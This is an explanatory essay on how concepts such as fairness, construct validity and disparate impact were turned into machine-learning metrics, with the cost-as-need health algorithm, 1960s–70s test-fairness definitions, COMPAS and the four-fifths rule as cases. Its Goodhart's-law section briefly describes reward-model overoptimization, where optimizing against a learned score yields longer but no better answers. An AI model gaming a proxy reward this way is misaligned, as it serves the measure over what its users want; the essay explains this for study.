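# Social-Science Concepts in Machine Learning: Which Survived Formalization, and What That Predicts for Interactive Alignment

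## How a social-science concept becomes a machine-learning problem

Machine learning fits a program to data so that it predicts or produces something useful, such as whether a borrower will repay, which patient needs a nurse, or what sentence should come next. Every such program needs a number to optimize, but people describe much of what they want from these programs with concepts such as fairness, trust and privacy. Psychologists, sociologists, economists, lawyers and political theorists were studying these concepts long before computer scientists were. Researchers have turned them into metrics, labels on training data and objectives for a program to maximize, and the formal version usually keeps the old name.

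Whether a social-science concept keeps its original meaning in machine learning varies from case to case. Seven cases follow: fairness, disparate impact, common ground, trust, deliberation, preference, and contextual integrity, which is a theory of privacy. They are unusually well documented and not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a general success rate. They are relevant to interactive alignment, a current family of research programmes that borrows several of the same concepts. Its central idea is that people and AI systems establish, maintain and repair alignment (roughly, the system doing what people want) by interacting, after deployment as well as in training.

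### Predicting cost in place of need

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programs that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems rely on commercial software to pick the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Outsiders can rarely examine how the tools work, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) draws on the inputs, outputs and objective of a widely used product, along with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

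The health system wanted to know who would benefit most from the program. Benefit is a *construct*, a concept that nobody can observe directly and that analysts have to infer from things they can observe. Two substitutions made it tractable. First, health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, which turns a question about cause and effect into one about prediction. Second, the developers measured need as total medical expenditure in the coming year, which insurance claims record to the dollar. This was their *operationalization* of need, meaning the procedure or formula used to measure a construct or turn it into data. Spending was a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the construct of interest, and also the *target variable*, the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict.

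The software used the previous year's claims, but not race, to give each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for enrollment, and the software referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

As a predictor of spending it did well. Write *R* for the risk score and *Y* for some outcome. The test of bias that Obermeyer and colleagues used is whether the average outcome at a given score is the same for both groups:

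E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

This roughly holds when *Y* is spending, since Black patients in the top 5% of scores went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. It fails when *Y* is health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anemia than White patients with the same score.

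Spending reflects the care a person receives, which depends on access as well as illness. Cost looked like a sensible proxy because sicker people do cost more on average, but at the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap. The article points to transport, competing demands from jobs and child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients, but doesn't estimate how much each contributes. To measure the effect on enrollment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

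They then trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, changing only the target variable:

| Target variable | Black patients in the top-scoring 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

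All three labels are defensible and the three models perform similarly, but the Black share of the selected group nearly doubles from the first label to the last. Human review did not make up the difference. The patients doctors enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% for random draws among patients with similar scores, and that gap was not statistically significant in the article's test.

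The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index of cost and health, and leaving the rest of the model alone, cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have tools for catching this kind of error before it reaches patients. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) adapted them for computational systems. It starts with the *measurement model*, a statistical model that links a construct to observable data. Suppose someone uses income to measure socioeconomic status. If *s* is the status, *i* the true income and *î* the recorded income, the measurement model is *s* = *i* and *î* = *i*. Both equations are assumptions. The first leaves out wealth, education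 and occupation. The second can fail too. Britain's Universal Credit system counted income over rolling one-month windows, so it could count two monthly paychecks as one month's pay and cut the claimant's benefit.

Averaging many measurements cancels out random errors, but not errors correlated with group membership. Jacobs and Wallach's example is height on dating websites, where both sexes exaggerate but men do so more often and by larger amounts. The health-care software had the same problem on a larger scale. Its measurement model was benefit = need and need = cost, and the error in the second equation was correlated with race.

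*Reliability* is whether a measure gives similar answers for similar inputs. The kind that matters most for software is test-retest reliability, which is whether the score stays about the same when the construct has not changed. Many American school districts have scored teachers with "value-added" models, which infer a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test results. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, a jump too large to reflect a change in teaching ability.

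A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, and most of the examples below are theirs.

| Aspect | One-line test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the numbers look plausible? | Income ranks a chief executive above a barista in status, as expected |
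| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrests, used to measure crime, miss many crimes and include false arrests |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with validated measures of the same construct? | A teacher with excellent reviews from her principal and colleagues got a low value-added score |
| Discriminant validity | Does it correlate with other constructs only as far as they are related? | A status measure that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
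| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that are not part of the measure? | Patients with equal predicted costs did not have equal health |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it bear out what researchers already know about the construct? | Low income goes with poor health, but wealthy students with small incomes break the pattern |
| Consequential validity | What happens to people when somebody uses the numbers? | Teachers under value-added scoring "teach to the test" |

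Machine-learning researchers ordinarily check whether a model predicts its own target variable on unseen data, which is easy to confuse with predictive validity. The cost model did well on that check but failed on predictive validity. Tests of convergent validity can also mislead, because a reoffending-risk score that uses arrests as its proxy will probably agree with other scores that do the same. That agreement shows very little about whether the scores measure the risk of reoffending.

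Applying the tests takes care. Only 18% of the patients picked for care management were Black, which Jacobs and Wallach treat as a warning sign about discriminant validity. But Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, so that figure alone does not show that the software passed them over. The evidence that it did comes from comparing patients' health at equal scores.

Some constructs are *essentially contested*, meaning that people understand them in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Jacobs and Wallach think these constructs can still be measured, provided the measurer states which understanding is being used. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make that a separate step. They distinguish the background concept (everything people mean by a word), the systematized concept (one explicit definition, tied to things one can observe), the instrument and the resulting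 measurements. Machine-learning researchers, they argue, often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Crowdworkers for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular benchmarks for stereotyping in language models, were given only a loose definition of a stereotype, so they had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a factually true generalization counts as one.

### What the available data allow

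In textbook measurement, researchers define a construct, design an instrument to measure it, and then collect data. Machine-learning teams more often start with data that somebody collected for another purpose. *Problem formulation* is the choice of what a model should predict or maximize, which data to use, and how to score success. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) observed this process during six months of fieldwork at a large American e-commerce and media company, where one of them worked as a data scientist.

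A subsidiary given the pseudonym CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. The company wanted to improve the quality of these "leads". Its staff disagreed about what quality meant, but settled on whether a given dealer would finance the person. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017, but few dealers reported their decisions back, and the data scientists declared it impossible to predict those decisions. The team then turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that differed between suppliers. The business analysts cited market wisdom that a score over 500 greatly improves a person's chances of getting a loan, so the team redefined a good lead as one with a score above 500. The models did barely better than chance near that threshold, and the project stopped.

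Passi and Barocas call this a "negotiated translation". Each substitution was reasonable given the data, but it also changed what the project was for. The dealer-matching version would have given most applicants some chance with at least one dealer. The credit-score version would have discarded everyone below 500, including some people like those dealers had financed before. But that version might also have pushed dealers away from their existing biases, so Passi and Barocas decline to say which was fairer, a question the staff never debated. This was one project at one company, though the fieldworker saw similar dynamics in other projects there.

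Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in later interviews for *Measurement as Bricolage*, which asked fifteen data scientists in education and health care how they had arrived at their target variables. Several held to fixed cutoffs for predictive accuracy but were flexible about validity. Unlike accuracy, which is a single number, validity has to be argued from several kinds of evidence. One interviewee adopted the standard metric for automated essay scoring, then found that the most accurate model never awarded the top mark, which dismayed students who would rewrite an essay dozens of times to get it. Guerdan and colleagues do not regard such improvisation as simply bad practice, since it sometimes produces good solutions that nobody would have planned. But the data alone cannot connect a target variable to the concept it stands for. As Radford and Joseph (2020)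 point out in *Theory In, Theory Out*, no technical method can settle whether votes or tweets are the better measure of partisanship, because that requires a theory of what partisanship is.

### The abstraction traps

Programmers learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore what surrounds it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe five traps that this habit sets for researchers who work on fairness:

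- The framing trap is to model only part of the system that is supposed to be fair, for example a risk score without the judge who may overrule it.
- The portability trap is to reuse a tool from one social setting in another where its assumptions do not hold.
- The formalism trap is to let a mathematical definition stand for the full meaning of a social concept.
- The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a new tool changes the behavior and values of the people around it.
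- The solutionism trap is to miss the possibility that the best answer involves no technology.

The formalism trap matters most for the cases that follow. When definitions conflict, researchers cannot use mathematics to choose between them. The acceptable balance of errors depends on the setting. If a résumé screen lets through a weak candidate, the employer wastes an interview, but if a risk score wrongly flags a defendant, that person may be kept in jail.

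It may also be that no definition is adequate, because formulas leave out some features of fairness. Fairness is partly *procedural*, since firing someone because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. It is *contextual*, because we have to know a particular society to tell which distinctions wrong people. It is also *contestable*, because courts, legislatures and social movements keep revising it, and anyone who fixes a definition in code takes a side in that argument.

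Selbst and colleagues would keep the mathematical definitions but have researchers ask which group's problem each one is meant to solve. The health-care case suggests how much a purely technical repair can do. The developers had a fairly clear idea of need but a poor label for it, and a better label removed most of the measured bias. But if part of a concept is a procedure, such as an employer's chance to justify a hiring test, changing the label cannot restore that part.

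### Goodhart's law

A valid measure can also become invalid. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen.

In the *regressional* form, proxy and goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting strongly for the proxy yields less of the goal than expected. A basketball team that drafts by height alone will get tall players who are not the best. In the *extremal* form, strong optimization leads to unusual cases where the old correlation no longer holds. In the *causal* form, the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons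 to give each output a single score. Informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting on its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. In the *adversarial* form, someone deliberately manipulates the proxy, as when schools game their value-added scores.

How bad this gets depends on how often extreme errors occur. Suppose a measure is *m* = *g* + *d*, where *g* is the true goal and *d* the discrepancy. If very large discrepancies are common compared with very large values of *g*, the cases with the highest *m* will mostly be cases with a huge error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of *d*, meaning how often extreme values occur. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure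 further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that *d* is independent of *g*. When both have light tails, dependence between them does not change the kind of effect. When only the discrepancy has a heavy tail, the paper gives an example in which over-optimization is harmful. The popular version of the law is therefore too sweeping, since some measures withstand a good deal of optimization. Checking measures on typical cases will not reveal which ones do, because the problem arises at extreme values.

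### Four questions for every case

We judge each of the following cases by the same four questions. The questions draw on the work above, but this set of criteria is our own.

1. Which parts of the source concept have a counterpart in the formal version?
2. Does the measure track the construct?
3. Does it still do so when developers train models on it or rules depend on it?
4. Do people use it, and does it change decisions?

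A concept can survive formalization on one question and fail on another, so saying that fairness or trust "survived formalization" means little without naming the question. Need in the health-care software is an example. On the first question, illness had a counterpart only insofar as it leads to spending, and access to care had none. On the second, the measure tracked need across patients in general but failed between Black and White patients with the same score. The third remains open because the study did not track whether cost and need diverged further once hospitals relied on the score, and the gap it found can be explained without gaming. On the fourth, the measure was a great success, which made its failure on the second so harmful.

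CarCorp's first definition of a good lead allowed for the fact that a borrower one dealer turns away could suit another, which the credit-score cutoff did not. But CarCorp never built a working model from that definition because the dealers had not shared their decisions.

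## Fairness in educational tests and in classifiers

Researchers have tried twice to define fairness with formulas. The first attempt, from about 1966 to 1976, dealt with American college-admission and employment tests. The second began around 2011 and deals with classifiers, programs that sort people or things into categories, such as likely and unlikely to repay a loan. A test is a simple classifier because it turns answers into a score, and a college or employer accepts the people above a cutoff. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, compared the two bodies of work and found that several of the newer definitions repeat older ones, sometimes exactly.

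### Bias in tests, 1966 to 1976

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination by larger employers and by universities that take federal money. People immediately asked whether standard tests broke the new law. In Illinois, a state examiner found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a Black applicant, because its five-minute screening test made no allowance for unequal backgrounds. The state supreme court then found that Myart had passed, so it declined to rule on whether the test was fair.

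Psychologists looked for a statistical definition of test bias, and Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, proposed the first formal one. It uses a regression line, which gives the average outcome to expect at each score, such as the college grades to expect at each score on the SAT admission test. By this definition, a test is biased against a group if a single line for everyone consistently predicts that group's grades too low, and biased in its favor if the line predicts them too high. Cleary compared Black and White students at three integrated colleges. At two of them, the groups' regression lines did not differ significantly. At the third they did, but the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to earn. Half a century later, Obermeyer and colleagues applied essentially the same check to the health-care software, with health in place of grades.

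In the same year, the psychologist Robert Guion defined hiring as unfairly discriminatory when people who are equally likely to succeed in a job are not equally likely to get it. He also recognized that this definition is difficult to apply, because an employer can observe who succeeds after hiring but not how likely each person was to succeed.

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that this kind of analysis assumed the outcome measure was perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased. He also considered whether a test was used fairly, not just whether the test itself was fair. A test can satisfy Cleary's definition and still lead a college to admit far fewer people from one group than would have succeeded there. He therefore proposed that each group's selection rate should be proportional to its success rate. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, the college should admit them at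 rates in the ratio 50 to 80, using different cutoffs if necessary.

Richard Darlington, also in 1971, put these ideas into one notation. Let *A* be group membership, *R* the test score, *Y* the later outcome and ρ the correlation between two of them. Each definition of fairness then fixes how strongly group and score should correlate. Suppose that group and outcome correlate at 0.2 and that the test is a middling predictor, with a score-outcome correlation of 0.5:

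| Definition | Fair value of ρ(*A*,*R*) | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| At a given score, group is unrelated to outcome (Cleary's idea) | ρ(*A*,*Y*) / ρ(*R*,*Y*) | 0.4 |
| Selection in proportion to success (Thorndike's idea) | ρ(*A*,*Y*) | 0.2 |
| At a given outcome, group is unrelated to score | ρ(*A*,*Y*) × ρ(*R*,*Y*) | 0.1 |
| Group is unrelated to score | 0 | 0 |

The same test cannot meet any two of these. Cleary's version also has an odd property, which is that a worse test may correlate more strongly with group and still count as fair. Halve the test's predictive correlation to 0.25 and the fair value doubles to 0.8, while the value in the third row falls to 0.05. Below 0.2 Cleary's version has no solution, because no correlation can exceed 1. The first three definitions agree only if the test predicts perfectly or if group and outcome are uncorrelated. Thorndike's value is always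 the geometric mean of the ones above and below it, but Darlington did not expect that to settle anything, since "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody." (As Hutchinson and Mitchell note, the translation into correlations seems to hold only when the variables follow a multivariate normal distribution.)

Darlington preferred that the institution make the value judgment openly. It would decide how much weight to give to admitting members of a particular group, express that weight as a number of points *k* on the outcome scale, and select on that basis.

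Cole's *Bias in Selection* took the applicant's point of view with an "equal opportunity" model, under which people who would succeed if selected should have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to. Cole then worked out what each rule would do in several hypothetical cases. In one, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. The two groups have identical regression lines, so the test is unbiased by Cleary's definition. But the minority group has lower average scores, and 31% of its members would succeed if selected, compared with 50% of the majority.

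| Selection rule | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted outcome | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| In proportion to success rates | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal chance for those who would succeed | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Darlington's adjustment, with *k* set at half a point | 20% | 20% |

Cole's figures imply that under the first rule about one in ten of the minority applicants who would have succeeded get a place, compared with more than one in three in the majority. Under the equal opportunity rule the chance is 32% in both groups. Cole pointed out that when a test predicts poorly for a group, ranking by predicted outcome usually makes it harder for that group's able members to get in. The equal opportunity rule selects more of them and shifts the burden of the poor predictor to the institution, which gets a lower expected success rate among those it selects.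 The drop was modest in Cole's examples. In the two cases where it was largest, the rate fell from 88% to 81% and from 81% to 75%.

### Why the work stopped

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fair selection. In the lead article, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick reviewed the existing definitions of fairness and added new ones, including one that required equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. They rejected that definition because they mistakenly believed it could hold only if both groups had the same success rate. After this issue, research on mathematical definitions of test fairness largely stopped.

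In a 2001 article, Cole and Michael Zieky looked back on this work and called the results "ultimately disappointing." Nobody had found a generally accepted way to tell whether a test was fair, and the profession's idea of fairness often conflicted with the public's. People outside the field worried most about the misuse of test results, and test makers had done little to stop that misuse.

The participants gave their own reasons in the 1970s. Several came to think that choosing between definitions meant choosing between values. Robert Linn, who had described another criterion in 1973, wrote in 1976 that the models contained implicit values that needed to be addressed explicitly. Petersen and Novick thought that group parity could legitimize the discrimination it was meant to correct, and wanted institutions to maximize expected social utility instead. They also complained that the definitions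 obscured the real problem of finding a rational basis for compensating disadvantaged people. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that the research had drifted away from what politicians, courts and the public needed. All of these reasons are plausible, but they come from the participants' writings and a later reading of them, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

One line of work that did last is checking individual test questions for *differential item functioning*, which occurs when people of equal ability have different chances of answering a question correctly depending on their group. Test makers examine the questions that show it and may drop them. Since they usually measure ability by the score on the whole test, the check can find a question that is out of line with the others, but it would miss a bias that all the questions share. I think the check survived because it addresses a narrower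 problem and test makers can act on the result.

In 1981 the United States Employment Service adopted a policy close to Darlington's fourth definition. It began to report applicants' test scores as percentiles within their own ethnic group, which gives every group the same distribution of scores. There was no public debate beforehand. By the middle of the decade the practice, known as "race-norming", was highly controversial, and Congress banned it in 1991.

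### The same definitions in machine learning

Computer scientists began to work on fairness in earnest about twenty years later. They call a case "positive" when the model predicts the outcome in question, such as graduating or committing a crime. The *true positive rate* is the share of people with the outcome for whom the model predicts it. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome for whom the model predicts it. *Precision*, or positive predictive value, is the share of positives that are correct. Most of the standard definitions of fairness require one or more of these to be equal across groups.

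| Modern definition | Requirement | Forerunner in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The model flags the same share of each group | Darlington's zero correlation, a weaker condition |
| Equality of opportunity | Equal true positive rates | Cole, identical |
| Equalized odds | Equal true and false positive rates | Petersen and Novick, identical |
| Predictive parity | Equal precision | Linn, identical |
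| Sufficiency | At a given score, the outcome is equally common in each group | Cleary, equivalent if the variables are normally distributed |
| Individual fairness | Similar people get similar results | Guion, a special case |

Hutchinson and Mitchell found no modern counterpart to Thorndike's ratio. The two fields share methods as well as definitions. One way to achieve equalized odds is to train a model as usual and then choose a separate threshold for each group, which is how Cole proposed to achieve equal opportunity.

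Demographic parity is the simplest definition of fairness and the easiest to satisfy while still treating people unfairly. An employer can choose carefully among applicants from one group and at random from the other, and still hire equal shares of both. Demographic parity can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, gives the example of predicting reoffending. If men reoffend more often than women, flagging both at the same rate could keep women in prison longer even though they are less likely to reoffend.

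Individual fairness avoids comparisons between group averages, but somebody has to decide which people are similar before the formula can be applied. For example, they must decide whether two applicants with the same grades are similar if one of them also worked thirty hours a week.

### Why error rates and precision conflict

Equal precision and equal error rates both sound reasonable, and the conflict between them takes only a few lines to derive. Let *p* be a group's base rate, the share of its members who have the outcome. Out of *N* people, *pN* have it, and the model correctly flags TPR × *pN* of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, where PPV is the precision. Multiplying these together gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

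FPR = TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If two groups have the same true positive rate and the same precision, their false positive rates depend only on their base rates. For example, a model might have a true positive rate of 0.7 and a precision of 0.7 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group, the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people have the outcome. The model correctly flags 350 of them and wrongly flags 150 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 0.30. In the second group, the base rate is 0.2. The model correctly flags 140 of the 200 people who have the outcome and wrongly flags 60 of the other 800, a false positive rate of 0.075. Someone who will not have the outcome is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

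Designers could instead equalize the error rates, with a true positive rate of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.30 in both groups. In the second group, the model would then produce 140 correct flags and 240 wrong ones, so its precision there would drop to 37%. Better engineering can reduce all the errors, but as long as some false positives remain and the base rates differ, the groups must also differ in precision, true positive rate or false positive rate.

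This became a public argument in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who had *not* reoffended, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk more often than White ones. Researchers who defended the tool found that Black and White defendants with the same rating had gone on to reoffend at similar rates. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) explains that the first finding means COMPAS lacked equal false positive rates, and the second means it had predictive parity. Both can be true, and with different base rates some disparity of this kind was unavoidable. Two proofs from the same period cover risk scores more generally. They show that a score can mean the same thing in both groups, and also be balanced between them both for people who have the outcome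 and for people who don't, only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

Both sides addressed questions that matter, since a judge who sees a high-risk rating wants to know how often such ratings are right, and a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting one anyway. Both analyses relied on what the justice system recorded because they could not observe reoffending itself. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rates are wrong whichever metric is used.

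The dispute also shows that unequal error rates alone don't establish that a test is biased. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, consider a test that measures ability in the same way in two groups. If one group has higher average ability but the same spread, the test will have a higher true positive rate and higher precision in that group. In the other group, a smaller share of people have ability above the cutoff, and those who do tend to be only just above it, where a small measurement error is enough to fail them. An unbiased test will therefore usually violate equalized odds, though the unequal errors may still be unacceptable.

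### What the formulas leave out

All the group definitions use only group, score or decision, and outcome, so nothing else can affect whether they are satisfied. Moritz Hardt and colleagues, who brought equality of opportunity into machine learning in 2016, described two situations with different causes and showed that no test using only these data could tell them apart. The psychologist Anne Anastasi had made much the same point about test scores in 1961. For example, a group may repay fewer loans because employers shut its members out of steady jobs, or for some unrelated reason, and the metrics would be identical. Much of the disagreement about fairness is over whether a lender should respond differently in the two cases.

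Demographic parity also ignores procedure, meaning how a model reaches its decisions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favors a group on one feature and penalizes it on another, so that the two effects cancel out. The outcomes satisfy demographic parity even though the model treats the groups differently. Ferrara proposes breaking each decision down into the contributions of individual features, then training a second model to predict people's group from those contributions alone. If the second model does better than chance, the first reaches its decisions differently for different groups.

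Ferrara's other complaint is that most metrics treat people as isolated data points. A system that recommends contacts on a social network, or routes through a city, distributes attention and customers among connected people and businesses. If it favors those who already have plenty of either, the harm comes from the pattern of connections and may not appear in any single prediction. This structural account widens what auditors can measure, but the solutions are still measurements, and the "process" they cover is the inside of a model. The procedures that Selbst and colleagues had in mind also include what employers and courts do. A feature breakdown can help a person challenge a decision, but an employer or court still has to hear the appeal.

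Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, argues against reading a trade-off between two formulas as a trade-off between two values. Policy discussions often assume that a fairer model must be less accurate, but a fairness constraint only guarantees that the best model satisfying it has no lower error than the best model overall. The two may well have about the same error, because many different models usually predict about equally well and some of them may meet the constraint. Accuracy here also means only accuracy about the target variable. In the health-care case, switching the target from cost to chronic conditions made the model worse at finding expensive patients, but better at finding sick ones and fairer to Black patients.

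The best defense of the formulas is that they made hidden choices explicit. Until the impossibility results, each side in the COMPAS dispute could suppose that the other had made a mistake. The results showed that they had to argue about which errors matter more. Binns describes "fairness" in machine learning as a placeholder for several egalitarian ideals, and notes that people have to choose between the metrics before the technical work can start. Darlington's *k* similarly turned a vague wish to favor a group in admissions into a number that others could dispute.

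I find this defense convincing but limited. It is useful to show people that they cannot have two things at once, but the proofs only reveal choices that can be stated in terms of groups, scores and outcomes. They don't help us decide whether the outcome is worth predicting, whether a court should use predictions at all, or who gets to choose. Testing researchers had got stuck on roughly that last question by 1976.

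### The metrics in 2025 and 2026

The second attempt has already lasted longer than the first. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) screened 1,722 publications and classified the 95 that met its criteria. Research is still growing, and most of it concerns methods and algorithms, especially group metrics and corrections applied to a model's output after training. Much less of it addresses individual fairness or the root causes of bias. Few of the studies involved industry, and most of the solutions were at a low to medium level of technical readiness. The sample came from a search of one database for "software" and "fairness", so it is better evidence of what researchers publish than of what companies do. Outside research, the most familiar fairness number is probably the four-fifths ratio, which came from employment regulation.

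Auditors who use the metrics often compare a single number with a fixed threshold. Ferrara objects that this is unreliable for small groups, such as older women of one ethnicity. If the true positive rate for a group is 70% and the data contain only 20 relevant people, the measured rate could easily be 60% or 80% by chance. A fixed threshold will therefore produce false alarms in small groups, and it may miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara would replace it with statistical tests that account for group size and give an inconclusive result when there are too few people to tell.

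These definitions are harder to apply to language models. If a company uses one to sort résumés into "interview" and "reject", it is a classifier and they all apply. But most language model output is open-ended text. An answer to a question about careers has no obvious false positive rate, because there is no yes-or-no decision and no later outcome to check it against. One substitute is to change only a name or pronoun in the prompt and compare the answers. This resembles counterfactual fairness, which requires a decision to be the same as it would have been had the person belonged to another group. The comparison works for a reference letter, but the right answer to a medical question may depend on the patient's sex, and a model that ignored it would be worse for everyone. Another substitute is a benchmark of stereotyped sentences, but it is easy to build one without defining a stereotype,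 as Wallach and colleagues' criticism of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs shows.

Cleary treated bias as a property of the test, while Thorndike, Linn and Cole treated fairness as a property of how an institution used it. Cleary worked for the Educational Testing Service, whose tests went to many colleges with different applicants and numbers of places. A company that sells a general-purpose language model is in the same position as the test maker. It can check for some kinds of bias in advance, but the error rates that affect a job applicant depend on the employer's prompt, cutoff and pool of candidates.

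### Fairness on the four questions

The mathematical definitions of fairness preserve comparisons between groups. They also preserve the principle of treating like cases alike, if someone supplies a measure of likeness. The standard group metrics don't represent the history behind a disparity, or a person's right to be given reasons for a decision and to appeal it.

**Validity.** Measures of the same construct should agree. The fairness measures provably disagree whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, which is strong evidence that they measure different things. Each can be a valid measure of something narrower, such as how false positives are distributed across groups, if the recorded outcome is sound. Thorndike's complaint that outcome measures go unquestioned still applies to most of them.

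**Behavior under optimization.** A classifier can satisfy a fairness metric while defeating its purpose, for example by selecting at random from one group or through biases that cancel out. Harm can also appear over time. A bank that equalizes approval rates by making loans people cannot repay may leave them with worse credit than before. Most of these cases are constructed examples or models, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

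**Use in practice.** When Cole wrote, most institutions selected people on predicted outcomes, the approach that suited the institutions best. Test makers came to check routinely for differential item functioning. Race-norming was used in decisions before Congress outlawed it. The modern fairness metrics dominate the research literature and have shaped public debate, especially about COMPAS, but there is little evidence that they have changed many decisions.

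## Disparate impact as a legal procedure and as a ratio

The four-fifths ratio comes from American employment law, where it is a small part of a much longer procedure. US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* means using a rule that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another without a good enough business reason, whatever the employer intended. For example, an employer that required a high-school diploma from its night cleaners could be liable if the requirement excluded far more applicants of one race and had nothing to do with cleaning. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as amended in 1991, covers both kinds in employment, and other statutes cover housing and credit.

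### The legal procedure

A disparate impact case has three parts, which Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) describe in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*. First, the plaintiff has to show statistically that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group and that the practice causes the gap. This requires a population to compare against. If the complaint is that the fire department hires too few women for Brooklyn, the comparison could be with the population of Brooklyn or with all of New York City, where the applicants come from. Some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population.

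They also need a statistical test. Two common ones, the chi-square test and Fisher's exact test, estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Their results usually agree, but in a 2016 case in San Francisco, one expert found a significant disparity using the chi-square test and another found none using Fisher's. When the results conflict, the court has to decide which test suits the facts.

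If the statistical evidence is sound, the employer can defend the practice as a business necessity, but it has to show how the requirement relates to the goals of the job. The third part is the search for a less discriminatory alternative. A bank that finds one while preparing its defense has to adopt it, and should then repeat the full assessment on the new model. A large gap can therefore be lawful if the employer has a good reason for it and no workable alternative.

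### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 several federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, the agencies divide each group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. They generally treat a result below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, which here means the same as disparate impact. The rule helps agencies with limited resources decide what to pursue. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and two examples show why.

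Suppose an employer hires 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men. The ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. But 3 and 4 is the closest an employer can get to dividing seven jobs evenly between two groups of ten. By Fisher's test, chance alone would always produce a gap at least this large. If the employer had hired one more woman, the ratio would have been 1.

Suppose a much larger employer hires 42.5% of 10,000 women and 50% of 10,000 men. The ratio is 0.85, which passes. The standard error of the difference is about 0.7 percentage points, so the 7.5-point gap is more than ten standard errors, and chance would practically never produce it. At the men's rate, the employer would have hired 750 more women.

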